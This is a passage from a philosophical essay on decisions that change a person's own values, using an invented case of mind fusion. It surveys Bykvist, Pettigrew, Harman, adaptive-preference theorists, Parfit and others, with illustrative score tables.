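|---|---|---|
| Ana, unfused | 8 | 2 |
| The fused mind | 3 | 9 |

Whichever she chooses, she will prefer the life she has. Philosophers disagree about which of the four numbers should guide her.

### Going by what she wants now

Under the simplest rule, Ana should do what she prefers at the time of choosing. She rates staying at 8 and joining at 2, so she should stay. The rule rests on the idea that a reason has to connect with something a person cares about when she acts. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* defends a strict version of this idea, named after David Hume, in which people have a reason to do something only if it serves a desire they have now.

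Thomas Nagel attacked this view with the case of someone who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, although the desire will not last. Nagel thought this was clearly irrational. Pettigrew (2018) gives a similar example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so his present tastes seem a poor guide to whether he should pay.

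A defender of the rule can answer that Erik wants the trip only if he will still enjoy it. Some desires have no such condition. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that a person can want to be honest in future even if by then he will be dishonest and no longer care about honesty. So Ana should ask why she chose 2. If she objects to fusion only because she expects to be miserable, the clinic's test should change her mind. If she thinks private thought is worth having even for someone who would no longer miss it, the test gives her no reason to revise her 2.

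The rule is harder to defend when people do not care about their own futures. A student who is indifferent to his old age still seems to have a reason to save for it. Derek Parfit raised this kind of objection, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks he was partly right, because the reasons people will have later sometimes have authority now. But the student will probably grow old whatever he wants now, and his older self will have to live on what he saved. The fused mind's wishes will exist only if Ana creates them. If she refuses, nobody will have an unfulfilled wish to be fused. The student's case therefore shows that some future preferences count now, but not that the fused mind's preference does.

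### Judging each life from the inside

Krister Bykvist thinks what matters is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it. His 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* starts with someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and married if she stays single. She cannot use her preferences to decide which life is better, because each choice reverses them.

In 2007 Bykvist set out such cases in grids like Ana's and advised readers to "think diagonally". The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds Ana's 8 for a separate life and the fused mind's 9 for a joined one. Since 9 is higher, joining would be better for her. The 2 and the 3 don't count, because each is a score for a life that the person giving it is not leading.

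He has a good argument for ignoring them. Suppose a woman can choose between two careers. If she takes the first, she will hate her life and think the other career would have been just as bad. If she takes the second, she will love her life and think the other would have been just as good. She doesn't prefer one career to the other in either life, so if we judged only by such preferences, we would have to call the careers equally good for her, even though she would hate one life and love the other.

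Bykvist also explains why Ana cannot simply defer to whichever preference she ends up with. Whichever option she chose would turn out to have been better, so she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what she ought to do. His rule avoids this because the 8 and the 9 are the same whatever she decides.

The drawback of the rule is that it gives no weight to Ana's present horror. If she rated joining at 0 instead of 2, the advice would still be to join. Bykvist can reply that he is describing what is good for a person, and that she may have other reasons for acting, such as a promise to her dying father. This is fair, but Ana's attachment to privacy is partly a view about what is good for her.

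The rule also fits Ana's case less neatly than it appears to in the grid. To keep things simple, Bykvist assumes that a person holds the same attitude throughout each possible life. But if Ana joins, her life will include decades in which she would have rated joining at 2, followed by years in which the fused mind rates it at 9. Bykvist treats changes within one life as a separate problem in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*. Comparing 9 with 8 therefore ignores Ana's attitude at the time she has to choose, and any rule that includes that attitude needs a way to weight it.

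### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew came to the problem through wondering, for more than a decade, whether to adopt a child. He knew that he might come to value time with the child more than the time with friends that he would lose. He suggests that a person is rather like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as the chief executive who has to decide on behalf of them all.

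Pettigrew thinks the chief executive may rely on her own estimate of the facts, because every self has the same interest in getting the facts right. But the other selves could complain if only her values counted. So for each possible life, she should take a weighted average of how the selves in that life rate it. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she should multiply each average by the probability of that life and add the results.

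In Ana's case the outcomes are certain. Let w be the weight she gives her present self, which leaves 1 − w for her later self. If she stays, both selves rate the life they share at 8:

Staying = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

If she joins, her present self rates that life at 2 and the fused mind rates it at 9:

Joining = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Joining wins only if 9 − 7w is more than 8, so w must be below 1/7. Ana would have to give the fused mind more than six-sevenths of the vote.

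| Rule | Staying | Joining | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 8 | 2 | Stay |
| Bykvist | 8 | 9 | Join |
| Pettigrew, equal weights | 8 | 5.5 | Stay |
| Pettigrew, one-tenth on the present self | 8 | 8.3 | Join |

The result depends on which selves Ana counts. Suppose she is 35 and each year of her life is one self with one vote. If she counts only her present and future selves, joining wins if the fused mind lives more than six years. If she also counts her 34 past selves, who would all have rated joining at 2, the fused mind would have to live more than 210 years for joining to win.

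Pettigrew opposes equal votes because they would often favour people who change their values to fit their surroundings. Someone in an oppressive society might have to choose between campaigning to improve it a little and learning to love it as it is. If she could learn to love it enough, that option would have the higher average. Pettigrew finds this monstrous, and even in milder cases we accuse people who adapt this way of selling out.

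His remedy is to let the weights depend on how closely the selves are connected. A later self gets more weight if it shares the present self's memories, beliefs, and values on the matter she is deciding. A past self can get more weight if it made sacrifices that benefited her. The fused mind might remember everything about Ana, but its values on privacy would be very different from hers. It would be hard to justify giving it more than six-sevenths of the weight, so under Pettigrew's rule she should probably stay.

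The remedy also has to work when the fused mind is much gladder to have joined. A fused mind might rate joining at 90 rather than 10, and equal votes would then give joining an average of 46, against 8 for not joining. Pettigrew considers a similar case, in which Fernando can now commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that at retirement he will want the money for his children. The more strongly the older Fernando wants it, the further his values are from the younger man's and the less weight they get. Pettigrew says that the stronger desire and the lower weight balance out.

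For Ana they balance only if the weight falls fast enough. A fused mind that rates joining at 9 needs almost 86 per cent of the vote to get its way, while one that rates it at 90 needs only about 7 per cent. Whether its share drops below the share it needs depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of values, and it is hard to see why any one measure should be the right one.

### Is a nine the same for both minds?

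Bykvist's comparison and Pettigrew's average both work only if Ana and the fused mind rate things on the same scale. Pettigrew compares assuming this too easily to averaging a mix of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. The fused mind may simply give higher ratings, so that its 9 describes a life Ana would call a 7 if she felt the same satisfaction. Under Bykvist's rule, she should then stay. Under Pettigrew's, joining would score 7 − 5w, which is below 8 whatever weight she chose.

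Gambles can measure how strongly one person wants things. We fix numbers for the best and worst outcomes she can think of, then find the lowest chance of getting the best rather than the worst that she would accept in place of some outcome in between. This doesn't let us compare her numbers with anyone else's. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 has been suggested, but the numbers would then depend on what each person can imagine. If a man imagined more terrible tortures, his number for lemon ice cream would rise even though his tastes hadn't changed, because the outcomes between his worst and best would move up the scale. If a fused mind could imagine pleasures beyond Ana's reach, its ordinary satisfactions would move down the scale and look smaller than they were.

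Another suggestion is to find something that both minds value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew replies that people never value the ice cream on its own. They value a whole life in which they eat it, and when someone's values change, so does their rating of nearly every whole life. The fused mind would be valuing ice cream as part of a life it loves.

His own proposal relies on comparing differences. The fused mind may remember how much better Ana thought staying was than joining, a gap of 6 on her scale (8 against 2). It might report that its opinion of joining has risen by a little more than that gap (from 2 to 9) and its opinion of staying has fallen by a little less (from 8 to 3). Two such comparisons, if exact, would put both minds on one scale.

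This is a sensible method for someone looking back on a new job. It is less reliable here because the fused mind would have to remember exactly how strongly Ana felt about something it no longer cares about. Ana also needs the answer before the fused mind exists, so at best she could ask other fused minds about their own pasts.

Bykvist is less worried. He points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that one woman loves her partner more than another man loves his. He adds that no common scale is needed when a person would like one life and dislike the other. If the fused mind rated its own life at 4, below the point of indifference, his rule would favour staying however generous either mind was with its scores. But in Ana's case both minds like the life they have, and their invented scores differ by one point. No method of comparing minds is precise enough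 to justify an irreversible decision based on that difference.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make choices by imagining how they will look back on them. Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she could either work on her paper or see a film. She decided that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had, and this looks like good reasoning.

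But a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she had him. Few people would conclude that she should conceive now. And if she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning supports both choices.

Harman thinks the young mother's love for her son makes it reasonable for her not to wish him away, even if she admits that her life would have gone better if she had waited. But before she conceives there is no child for her to love, so she does not yet have that reason. In the case of the paper, working will make things go better, and that is both the reason to work and the reason to be glad afterwards.

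Harman's most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. Without it, he will probably grow into a happy deaf adult whose deafness has done much to shape his friendships and character. He will be glad that nobody changed him, and his parents will love him as he is. Harman thinks these later attitudes are entirely reasonable, but she still thinks the parents should choose the implant. Her advice depends on the claim that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing, which many deaf people reject, but her point about reasoning does not. If Stevie is glad because of the person he has become, his gladness cannot show by itself that his parents had a reason to make him that person.

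She allows that expecting to be glad is usually some evidence that a choice is right, but lists several things that can defeat it. The later gladness may be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone pleased with choices that are ruining her. It may rest on misleading evidence. It may come from love for someone who exists because of the choice, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

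The last of these applies directly to Ana. A fused mind would probably find it hard to identify with the two separate people who would have gone on living in its place. It might also be attached to its own existence, much as a mother is attached to her child. In a similar example of Harman's, a man who likes being lazy and challenging authority might come out of Army Reserves training glad to be tough and respectful. She thinks this gladness gives him no reason to enlist. Her view is least intuitive in this example, since many people take up hard training because they want to change their tastes. But unlike Ana, these people already want the change.

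Harman's example of Mary suggests that Ana should not simply make whichever choice would leave her more strongly glad. Mary has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so fiercely that she could not bear the thought of its not existing. If she sensibly stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad, because, as Harman observes, prudence stirs less passion than love. The example does not refute Bykvist, who asks how Mary would feel about her life as a whole rather than about one decision in it. But it is a reason not to treat the fused mind's delight in having joined as a measure of how well its life is going.

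Pettigrew goes further, saying that this kind of reasoning always compares the wrong things. The fused mind would be glad because it rates joining at 9 and staying separate at 3, but none of the three rules uses the 3. Every verdict would be the same if the fused mind rated staying separate at 8.9 or at 0.

He illustrates this with two menus. On the first, a diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. On the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then gets the chocolate. With the first menu he will wish he had chocolate, and with the second he will be glad he got chocolate instead of sorbet. But the diner should obviously choose the first menu, because he will love what he eats.

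Harman and Pettigrew disagree less than this suggests. She treats later gladness as a sign that a choice was good, while he asks what should go into calculating how good it is. Gladness can be evidence that a choice was good without adding to its value, if the person is glad because the choice was good. Whether Ana should treat the fused mind's approval as evidence in favour of fusing therefore depends on what caused that approval.

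### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The fox's frustration changes his taste without his noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberate character planning, in which someone who cannot have a thing sets out to stop wanting it, as a Stoic might.

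If people are equally free to do something or not do it, necessity cannot explain why they want to do it. Given a ladder, the fox may find that he likes grapes after all, while a person who had learned from experience that grapes disagree with her would still refuse them. Elster's account therefore suggests testing linked couples' claims to be happy by offering them a safe and cheap way to unlink and seeing how many take it.

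The fable can also count against Ana. Nobody has ever been able to share another person's mind, so it is fair to suspect that people learned to praise privacy because they had no choice about it. But the clinic has now offered Ana the link, and she still refuses. Her refusal is therefore better evidence than the same opinion would have been a century earlier, even if old habits still influence it.

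While Elster looked at how a preference forms, Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), was more concerned with what the preference is for. She described women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. Their earlier contentment was not evidence that they had enough. Nussbaum concluded that societies should guarantee everyone certain central capabilities, such as bodily health and the use of practical reason, whether or not people complain about lacking them.

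This works well for clean water, because nobody seriously disputes that people need it, but less well for fusion, where the standard itself is disputed. An early version of Nussbaum's list, from 1992, included being able to live one's own life and nobody else's. Anyone who applied that item to a fused mind would have to call its contentment adaptive, but only because the list already excluded fusion.

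Serene Khader gives a more careful account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She reserves the criticism for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up if conditions improved and she thought about them. Khader also warns against assuming that such people have confused values. A woman who always eats last may know the value of food and also know that a quarrel with her husband's family would do her more harm. If half a town accepted links because employers demanded them, the workers might similarly be choosing the best of their bad options. We would learn more by removing the pressure and asking them again than by examining how rational they are.

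In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) criticises the way people apply this idea to disability, by assuming that disabled people who are glad to be as they are must be making do with something worse. That reasoning is circular without independent evidence that the condition is worse, and it dismisses the people best placed to supply that evidence. Few people raise the same doubt about those who are glad to be able to walk. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) defends the view that disability is not a defective or inferior condition, although it may be a harm in a restricted sense.

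People could insult a fused mind in the same way if it told them it liked its life and they replied that of course it would say that. But as *Disability, rationality, and justice* points out, people do adapt to mistreatment, and anyone who always takes their satisfaction at face value will leave injustices in place.

Begon, a philosopher at Durham University, offers a way to avoid both errors. She points out that people who call a preference adaptive may mean that it is irrational and a bad guide to the person's own interests, or only that it is a bad guide to what society owes that person. Someone who is happy without a wheelchair ramp may be entirely rational, and the town should still build one. Similarly, under Harman's argument, Ana can accept that the fused mind is right to be glad and has no reason to want separation, and still deny that its gladness gives her a reason to join.

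### Three ways to reach the same nine

Imagine three fused minds that all rate being joined 9 out of 10. The couple who became the first tried progressively stronger links, were well informed, and could stop at any stage. The second couple joined because unlinked people in their city could no longer find work or friends. The third couple had never wanted to fuse, but their implant made them content with fusion as soon as the surgeon switched it on.

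Ana can weigh these reports as she would any report from a fused mind that says it is glad to have fused. She can start by assuming that fusion is equally likely to be good or bad for people. As before, the figures are invented.

| How the approval came about | Chance of approval if fusion is good | Chance of approval if it is bad | Probability that fusion is good, after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
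| Informed trial | 80% | 30% | 0.80 ÷ 1.10 = 73% |
| No real alternative | 85% | 70% | 0.85 ÷ 1.55 = 55% |
| Approval installed by the implant | 100% | 100% | 1.00 ÷ 2.00 = 50% |

The third report is worthless as evidence because it is the most certain to be favourable. A second, independent report from an informed trial would raise Ana's confidence to about 88 per cent.

The trial counts as evidence because the couple could have come to a different conclusion and acted on it. They also knew what separate life was like, could return to it for most of the process, and can say what changed their minds. If the only reason they can give is that privacy no longer matters to them, Ana should give their approval less weight, even though they reached it freely. She would also need to hear from the couples who stopped halfway, since a clinic that counted only those who finished would find nearly everyone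 satisfied. The couple would still not have tried complete fusion before taking that last step.

Approval from people with no alternative is harder to interpret, because it mixes two comparisons. The second couple may prefer a joined life to a separate life without work or friends. Ana wants to know whether a joined life is better than a separate life in a town where people can live either way. She might learn something from their answer if the city restored jobs for unlinked people and made separation safe. If separation was impossible, restoring jobs would not help, and their contentment might only be a way of coping.

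Public policy already has a milder version of the third case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people, by changing how it presents their options, if the nudge leaves them better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that when a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values have changed. The implant produces approval more directly, whether or not the experience is good.

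Installed approval might still matter in another way. If a life is good for someone because she likes it, the third fused mind has a good life whatever produced the liking. Bykvist's rule would then let the clinic make fusion the better choice for anybody by making the fused mind like its life more. But he assumes that the preferences in his grids have already passed a check for being rational, autonomous and authentic. The third mind's contentment would probably fail that check, in which case the 9 doesn't belong in the grid.

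None of this would justify treating the third mind badly once it existed. It would be a conscious being that enjoyed its life and dreaded separation, and surgeons would need a very good reason to undo the fusion. Its preference would count heavily in a decision about its future, however that preference arose.

Ana may not be able to tell which kind of approval she is hearing about. A link that works well might also have an unintended calming effect, which users might attribute to the closeness. The clinic could check this by giving some volunteers the calming effect without linking them to anyone. If those volunteers became as enthusiastic about sharing minds as the linked couples, Ana could learn very little from the couples' enthusiasm about what sharing a mind is like.

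## Whose preference would it be after the minds had fused?

The usual rules for changing preferences assume that one person both makes a choice and lives with it. A lawyer who comes to care less about her work can be glad of it later, because she is the one who changed. A fused mind comes from two people, and if it is glad they fused, that gladness may belong to neither of them. So Ana has to ask whose approval it is before she decides how much it should count.

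### What would have to survive?

Derek Parfit, who considered fusion directly in his account of personal identity, distinguished two relations between a person at different times. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Psychological continuity needs only overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being forty, and so on back to the child. She is therefore continuous with the child but only weakly connected to her.

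In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that these relations, with the right kind of cause, are what matter in survival, and that identity is not. He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a new body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He could not be both of them, and nothing would make him one rather than the other. But his relation to each would contain everything that ordinary survival contains, so it would be strange to call the result death. He thought that whether he would still exist was an "empty question", because someone who knew all about the split would have nothing left to find out. He compared it to asking whether a political party that splits in two survives as one of its halves.

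Fusion is the opposite case, which Parfit first described in a 1971 paper. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. This person seems to remember both lives from the inside and need not lose any memories. But the two people's desires may conflict, in which case some must be lost. Parfit suggested that compatible desires would coexist. If one person plans to visit Venice and the other Padua, the resulting person can visit both. Conflicting desires would cancel out if they were equally strong. Otherwise the stronger one would survive in a weaker form. A Socialist who loves Wagner, fused with a Conservative who hates him, would become a "tone-deaf floating voter".

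Parfit thought the person who results from fusion would best be described as neither of the originals, because one person cannot be identical to two different people. But he denied that the originals should therefore regard fusion as death. Many people welcome treatments that change their characters, and he thought only the very self-satisfied would call such changes fatal. In his view, how good fusion is for someone depends on how closely she is connected to the resulting person and on what she thinks of that person's features. Being half as connected as usual need not be half as good as survival. For example, if hypnosis removed his laziness, his fear of flying and his memories of a wretched life, he would be less connected to his later self but might be better off.

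This explains why some people should fear fusion more than others. For someone whose life gets its meaning only from socialism and Wagner, fusing with the Conservative might be nearly as bad as death, because the resulting person would care about neither. Someone who has always wanted to be calmer might prefer fusing with a calm partner to staying as she is. Parfit wrote that "fusions, like marriages, could be either great successes, or disasters." Ana loves her private thoughts, so by his standard she has good reason to fear fusion.

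In 1971 Parfit also suggested that people could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion". Spouses who find they have planned badly can argue or divorce, but if a fused mind stopped caring about something that one partner had insisted on, there would be no separate partner left to object.

### The refusal that disappears

Suppose another couple, Ann and Bob, visit the clinic. Ann wants complete fusion at a strength of 9, and Bob opposes it at a strength of 4. These numbers are invented. Suppose the clinic fuses them anyway, and their desires combine by simple addition:

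9 − 4 = 5

The fused mind favours fusion at a strength of 5. If a doctor asks whether it approves of what happened, it will say yes, and the answer will give no hint that one of the two people refused. Very different couples could produce the same approval:

| Ann | Bob | Fused mind |
|---|---|---|
| Wants fusion at 9 | Opposes it at 4 | Favours it at 5 |
| Wants it at 5 | Is indifferent | Favours it at 5 |
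| Wants it at 2.5 | Wants it at 2.5 | Favours it at 5 |

Fusing a larger group could hide a stronger refusal. If twenty people each want fusion with strength 1 and one person opposes it with strength 10, their fused mind will favour it with strength 20 − 10 = 10. It would approve twice as strongly as Ann and Bob's fused mind, even though one of its members had opposed fusion far more strongly than Bob did.

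If the fused mind keeps Bob's memories, it can still report that he refused. The doctor should therefore ask what each of them wanted the night before, as well as whether the fused mind is glad now. The example also suggests that people with stronger desires survive fusion better, since Ann's wish only weakens while Bob's disappears. If most of their disagreements went the same way, the fused mind would be rather like a milder Ann.

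Simple addition may be the wrong model, however. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a hypothetical computer in orbit that exchanges information with 200 robots on a planet, and several ways such a system might settle conflicts. The stronger plan might win. Ann and Bob's fused mind would then favour fusion at 9, and Bob's opposition would not weaken that preference. Or the system might compromise. If a robot most wants to pick one flower and the computer most wants another, they might settle on a third that both rank second. The fused mind might similarly come to prefer a looser link.

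Addition also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose Bob objects because he has read that the implants fail after five years, and Ann, who hasn't heard this, is terrified of surgery. The fused mind, with his knowledge and her terror, might oppose fusion more strongly than Bob ever did. Other reasons might stop applying. Ann wanted to be close to Bob, who is no longer a separate person, and Bob wanted to keep an independence he has already lost, so their fused mind might hardly care either way. Addition also works only if Ann's 9 and Bob's 4 are on the same scale, which is as doubtful for two people as it was for Ana and her later self.

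A better model might change the 5, but it would not turn the fused mind's approval into Bob's consent. Bob refused while he was a separate person, and a preference the procedure produced cannot change that.

### One agent, or two who share a mind?

In his exchange with Danaher, Nyholm asked whether fusion would produce one agent or several agents with a shared mind. The answer determines whose good is at stake. If there is one agent, doctors and judges have only the fused mind's good to consider. The clinic may have wronged Bob, but nothing anyone does for the fused mind can compensate him. If there are two agents, Ann and Bob each still have their own good. The fused mind's 5 is then more like the result of a vote, and Bob can still complain that he lost.

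Zohny and Savulescu consider how doctors should deal with such patients. They describe a "harmonized pair", who share some thoughts and feelings but keep distinct identities, as a middle case between couples who merely text each other and those who merge completely. They think ordinary medical ethics is adequate for such a pair as long as each partner has identifiable interests. For example, one partner might want to talk about a shared experience that the other considers private, a disagreement couples already have about their holidays. If one wants an antidepressant and the other refuses it, doctors can start from ordinary ideas about dividing benefits and burdens fairly. If one wants to leave, separation may be justified, because it is hard to see why anyone should have to go on sharing experiences.

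Zohny and Savulescu would treat a completely merged couple as a single patient if it speaks with one mind and has coherent desires. Some odd questions would remain, such as which body should swallow the pills, and whether the patient may let one body waste away for the good of the whole. The rule is practical for a clinic, but a coherent voice is only weak evidence of a single subject. Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy with a split brain whose left hemisphere, when researchers asked about his future, wanted to be a draftsman, while the right wanted to be a racing driver. Since the left hemisphere usually controls speech in such patients, someone who only talked to them could easily miss what the right one wanted.

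A fully merged couple might likewise have two streams of consciousness, only one of which could report its experiences. Zohny and Savulescu also worry that one partner's mind might dominate a merger and leave the other "locked out". If Ann's side controlled what the fused mind said, its approval might be hers alone. A doctor could ask Bob whether he approved too, but only if the link could be switched off for an hour and his separate mind returned.

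Such a check could itself create a conflict. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a merged couple who return to their original minds for a few hours each week. The fused mind wants antidepressants, but one or both of the originals do not. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that there are three sets of wishes to weigh, and that how to weigh them will depend partly on social norms that do not yet exist. Being there for most of the week does not by itself give the fused mind the stronger claim, since a patient who is lucid for only an hour a day may still decide about her own treatment.

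Bob might try to protect himself with an advance directive, a document telling doctors what to do if he can no longer decide, which could instruct them to end the merger if his core values changed. But the fused mind might want to ignore it. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to the case of a patient with Parkinson's disease who asks for treatment only if it will preserve her personality. Electrodes in her brain ease her tremors but make her more impulsive. She then refuses an adjustment that might restore her old character, because she enjoys her new hobbies. They think directives are poorly suited to such cases. Doctors should take Bob's directive much more seriously if he is still one of two agents, because it then concerns his own life, than if the fused mind is a single new agent, since following it would end somebody else's existence.

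### Has anyone died?

Suppose Ann and Bob really become one subject, while both their bodies stay alive. One could argue that two lives have ended, because the fused mind is neither Ann nor Bob. If it is mostly Ann, perhaps only Bob's life has ended. Or perhaps nobody has died, since the philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1976 that people who fuse can both survive and share a single present, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac.

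Parfit would say that these are different descriptions of the same outcome, because once Bob knows which of his memories, desires and traits will carry over, he knows everything there is to know about his survival. This is persuasive if no soul or other deep fact makes people who they are. If one does, fusion might end Bob's life without any outward sign. Parfit himself expected always to have some doubts about his view, which he compared to the fear people feel at a window at the top of a skyscraper even when they know they are safe. Bob can have a good reason to refuse without settling whether fusion would kill him, because he can know that he would lose most of what he cares about.

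There may not even be a definite number of people. In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's example, there is one mind with 200 sets of cameras if the computer does all the thinking, and there are 200 minds if the robots do it all. In between, where the connections are fast and rich but incomplete, Schwitzgebel and Nelson think there may be no fact about how many minds or persons there are. If two minds were linked a little at a time until they were clearly one, it would be surprising for one tiny extra connection to turn two minds into one.

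Nature does contain sudden changes, as when cooling water turns to ice, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that we have no reason to expect one in every linked system, let alone at exactly the point where the number of persons changes. If there were always a definite fact about who is conscious, even when everything else changes smoothly, then two systems that work almost identically could contain very different numbers of people. In their later paper *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether there could be "7/8 of a conscious subject", and suggest that whole numbers of subjects may be an accident of how vertebrates usually develop.

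Their argument assumes that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, which some philosophers deny. If the argument is right, there may be no exact number of people who would die if someone destroyed a half-merged couple. A court would still need to choose a number, and two would be safer for as long as there is reasonable doubt. Mistakenly giving a fused mind an extra vote would do less harm than mistakenly denying Bob every protection the law gives him.

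### Does a shared feeling count once or twice?

Even if we know how many subjects there are, we still have to decide how to count what they share. Suppose Ann and a friend share only the feelings in one hand, and someone hits that hand with a hammer. There may be only one sensation, but two people suffer, and this seems about as bad as hitting the hands of two separate people. If two minds overlap almost completely, however, counting every pain twice seems excessive.

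One way to reconcile these reactions is to count each mental state once, and to accept that a sensation is good or bad mostly because of its effect on a wider mind. The Hogan twins may share the taste of ketchup even though one enjoys it and the other doesn't. Ann might fear for her career as a pianist after the hammer blow, while her friend is furious about a ruined holiday. They would share the sensation but not most of the suffering, so there would be two lots of suffering to count, whereas after complete fusion there would be only one.

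This works well for mild links, but has strange implications for complete fusion. Suppose two people each need an agonising operation, and a surgeon can fuse them until it is over. If we count each mental state once, fusing them might halve the suffering. But by the same reasoning, fusing would halve a happy couple's happiness, unless the fused mind was twice as happy. If we count subjects instead, and Lewis is right that both people continue, the fused mind's happiness counts twice. So how we count could decide whether fusion seems to make the world better or worse.

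Preferences raise the same problem. If each state counts once, the fused mind's wish to stay fused counts once, however many people it came from. Adding it to the earlier wishes to get 9 − 4 + 5 = 10 would count the same wishes twice, because the 5 is what was left of Ann's 9 after subtracting Bob's opposition of 4.

It is better not to weigh the fused mind's preference against the two earlier ones, because they bear on different decisions. Before the procedure, Ann and Bob are clearly two people, and Bob's refusal should be enough to stop it, even if the resulting mind would be delighted. The fused mind's preference affects what doctors may do afterwards, but it does not justify what the clinic did.

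### Could Bob live on as part of the whole?

Danaher and Petersen accept that complete fusion may end the self, and compare agreeing to it with agreeing to euthanasia or suicide. They think someone who can rationally consent to death, especially for the sake of something much more valuable, can also rationally consent to fusion. They add that fusion may be easier to justify, because parts of the person, including some of her sentience, would survive within the collective.

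The comparison with euthanasia gives Bob little reassurance, because people usually defend euthanasia as a way to end severe suffering, and he is healthy. It also matters which parts of him would continue. By Parfit's standard, the fused mind might preserve Bob's memories very well but lose his love of independence completely. That might be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about his memories, but Bob was trying to protect his love of independence.

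The continued existence of a part of someone is good only if that part is content, or at least able to object. Otherwise it could even make things worse. Danaher and Petersen distinguish fusion from slavery by saying that a slave keeps a sense of individuality but lacks freedom, whereas a person who dissolves into a collective may keep neither. But if some of Bob's sentience continues, it might include his wish to get out. A part of him that still wanted to leave, but could not do so or say so, would be uncomfortably close to the slave.

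Danaher and Petersen hope that members might share in a collective's much longer life. For that to happen, the collective would have to keep what it needs from each member after that person's body dies. Zohny and Savulescu ask whether a merged couple would need both brains to recall certain memories. If so, the death of one partner's body would be rather like a severe stroke for the fused mind. To preserve what came from that partner, the collective would need copies of it in other brains.

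Even with copies, the links to Bob could fade. Parfit imagined people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first, Eve, is continuous with the fiftieth person in the family tree through an unbroken chain, but that person may have none of the memories or traits that distinguished Eve from other people. A collective that kept taking in new members could come to resemble Bob as little as that person resembles Eve. If it lost a tenth of his remaining distinctive memories every decade, it would have about 4 per cent of them (0.9^30) left after 300 years.

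A single person who lived for 300 years might forget just as much, so this objection isn't specific to fusion. But she could keep returning to the memories she cared about most, while Bob would have to hope that the collective shared his priorities. In Parfit's 1971 paper, another imagined species fuses every autumn and divides every spring. After enough years, everyone alive might be a psychological descendant of everyone who had lived before a certain date. This would be a very weak form of immortality, since nobody would be especially close psychologically to any particular ancestor.

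Parfit found his view of identity consoling because it made death seem less bad to him. After he died, people would still remember his life and have thoughts that he had influenced. But if Bob finds such loose connections comforting, he can have them without fusing with anyone, for example by teaching his daughter to sail.

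## May people bring about a change of values in themselves or in others?

Few people would go from separate life to complete fusion in a day. Danaher and Petersen imagine a gradual path on which the values people hold at the time could justify each step, "even if this means we end up somewhere radically different". If so, a society could fuse without anyone acting against her own values, and every step would seem to pass Nyholm's test.

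### The path from 0 to 6

Suppose the path has seven stages, and living at each one changes people's values a little. At every stage, people approve of moving up one or two stages and reject anything further.

| Stage | What people share | Moves they approve of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only what they say and show | To 1 or 2 |
| 1 | Silent messages | To 2 or 3 |
| 2 | Moods | To 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Sights, sounds and touch | To 4 or 5 |
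| 4 | Memories and passing thoughts | To 5 or 6 |
| 5 | Nearly all thoughts and decisions | To 6 |
| 6 | Everything, as one mind | None left |

Ana would accept shared moods at stage 0, shared memories at stage 2, and fusion at stage 4. She would approve of each move when she made it, yet at stage 0 she rejects stage 6.

This is not a contradiction, because each approval comes from someone with different values. Ana may trust her doctor, and the doctor may trust his accountant, but it does not follow that Ana should trust the accountant. So approval at every step does not show that the people who began the process had any reason to welcome its result.

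Whether it is wise for Ana to accept shared moods depends on what she will be able to refuse later. If she knows she will take every later step she approves of at the time, accepting shared moods amounts to accepting fusion, and by her present values she should refuse. If she can stop at stage 2, she should accept.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a starker example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts, and he might be willing to take five pills. But after five pills, he cares slightly less about pacifism than he did originally. If he is still comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, he will take five more, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

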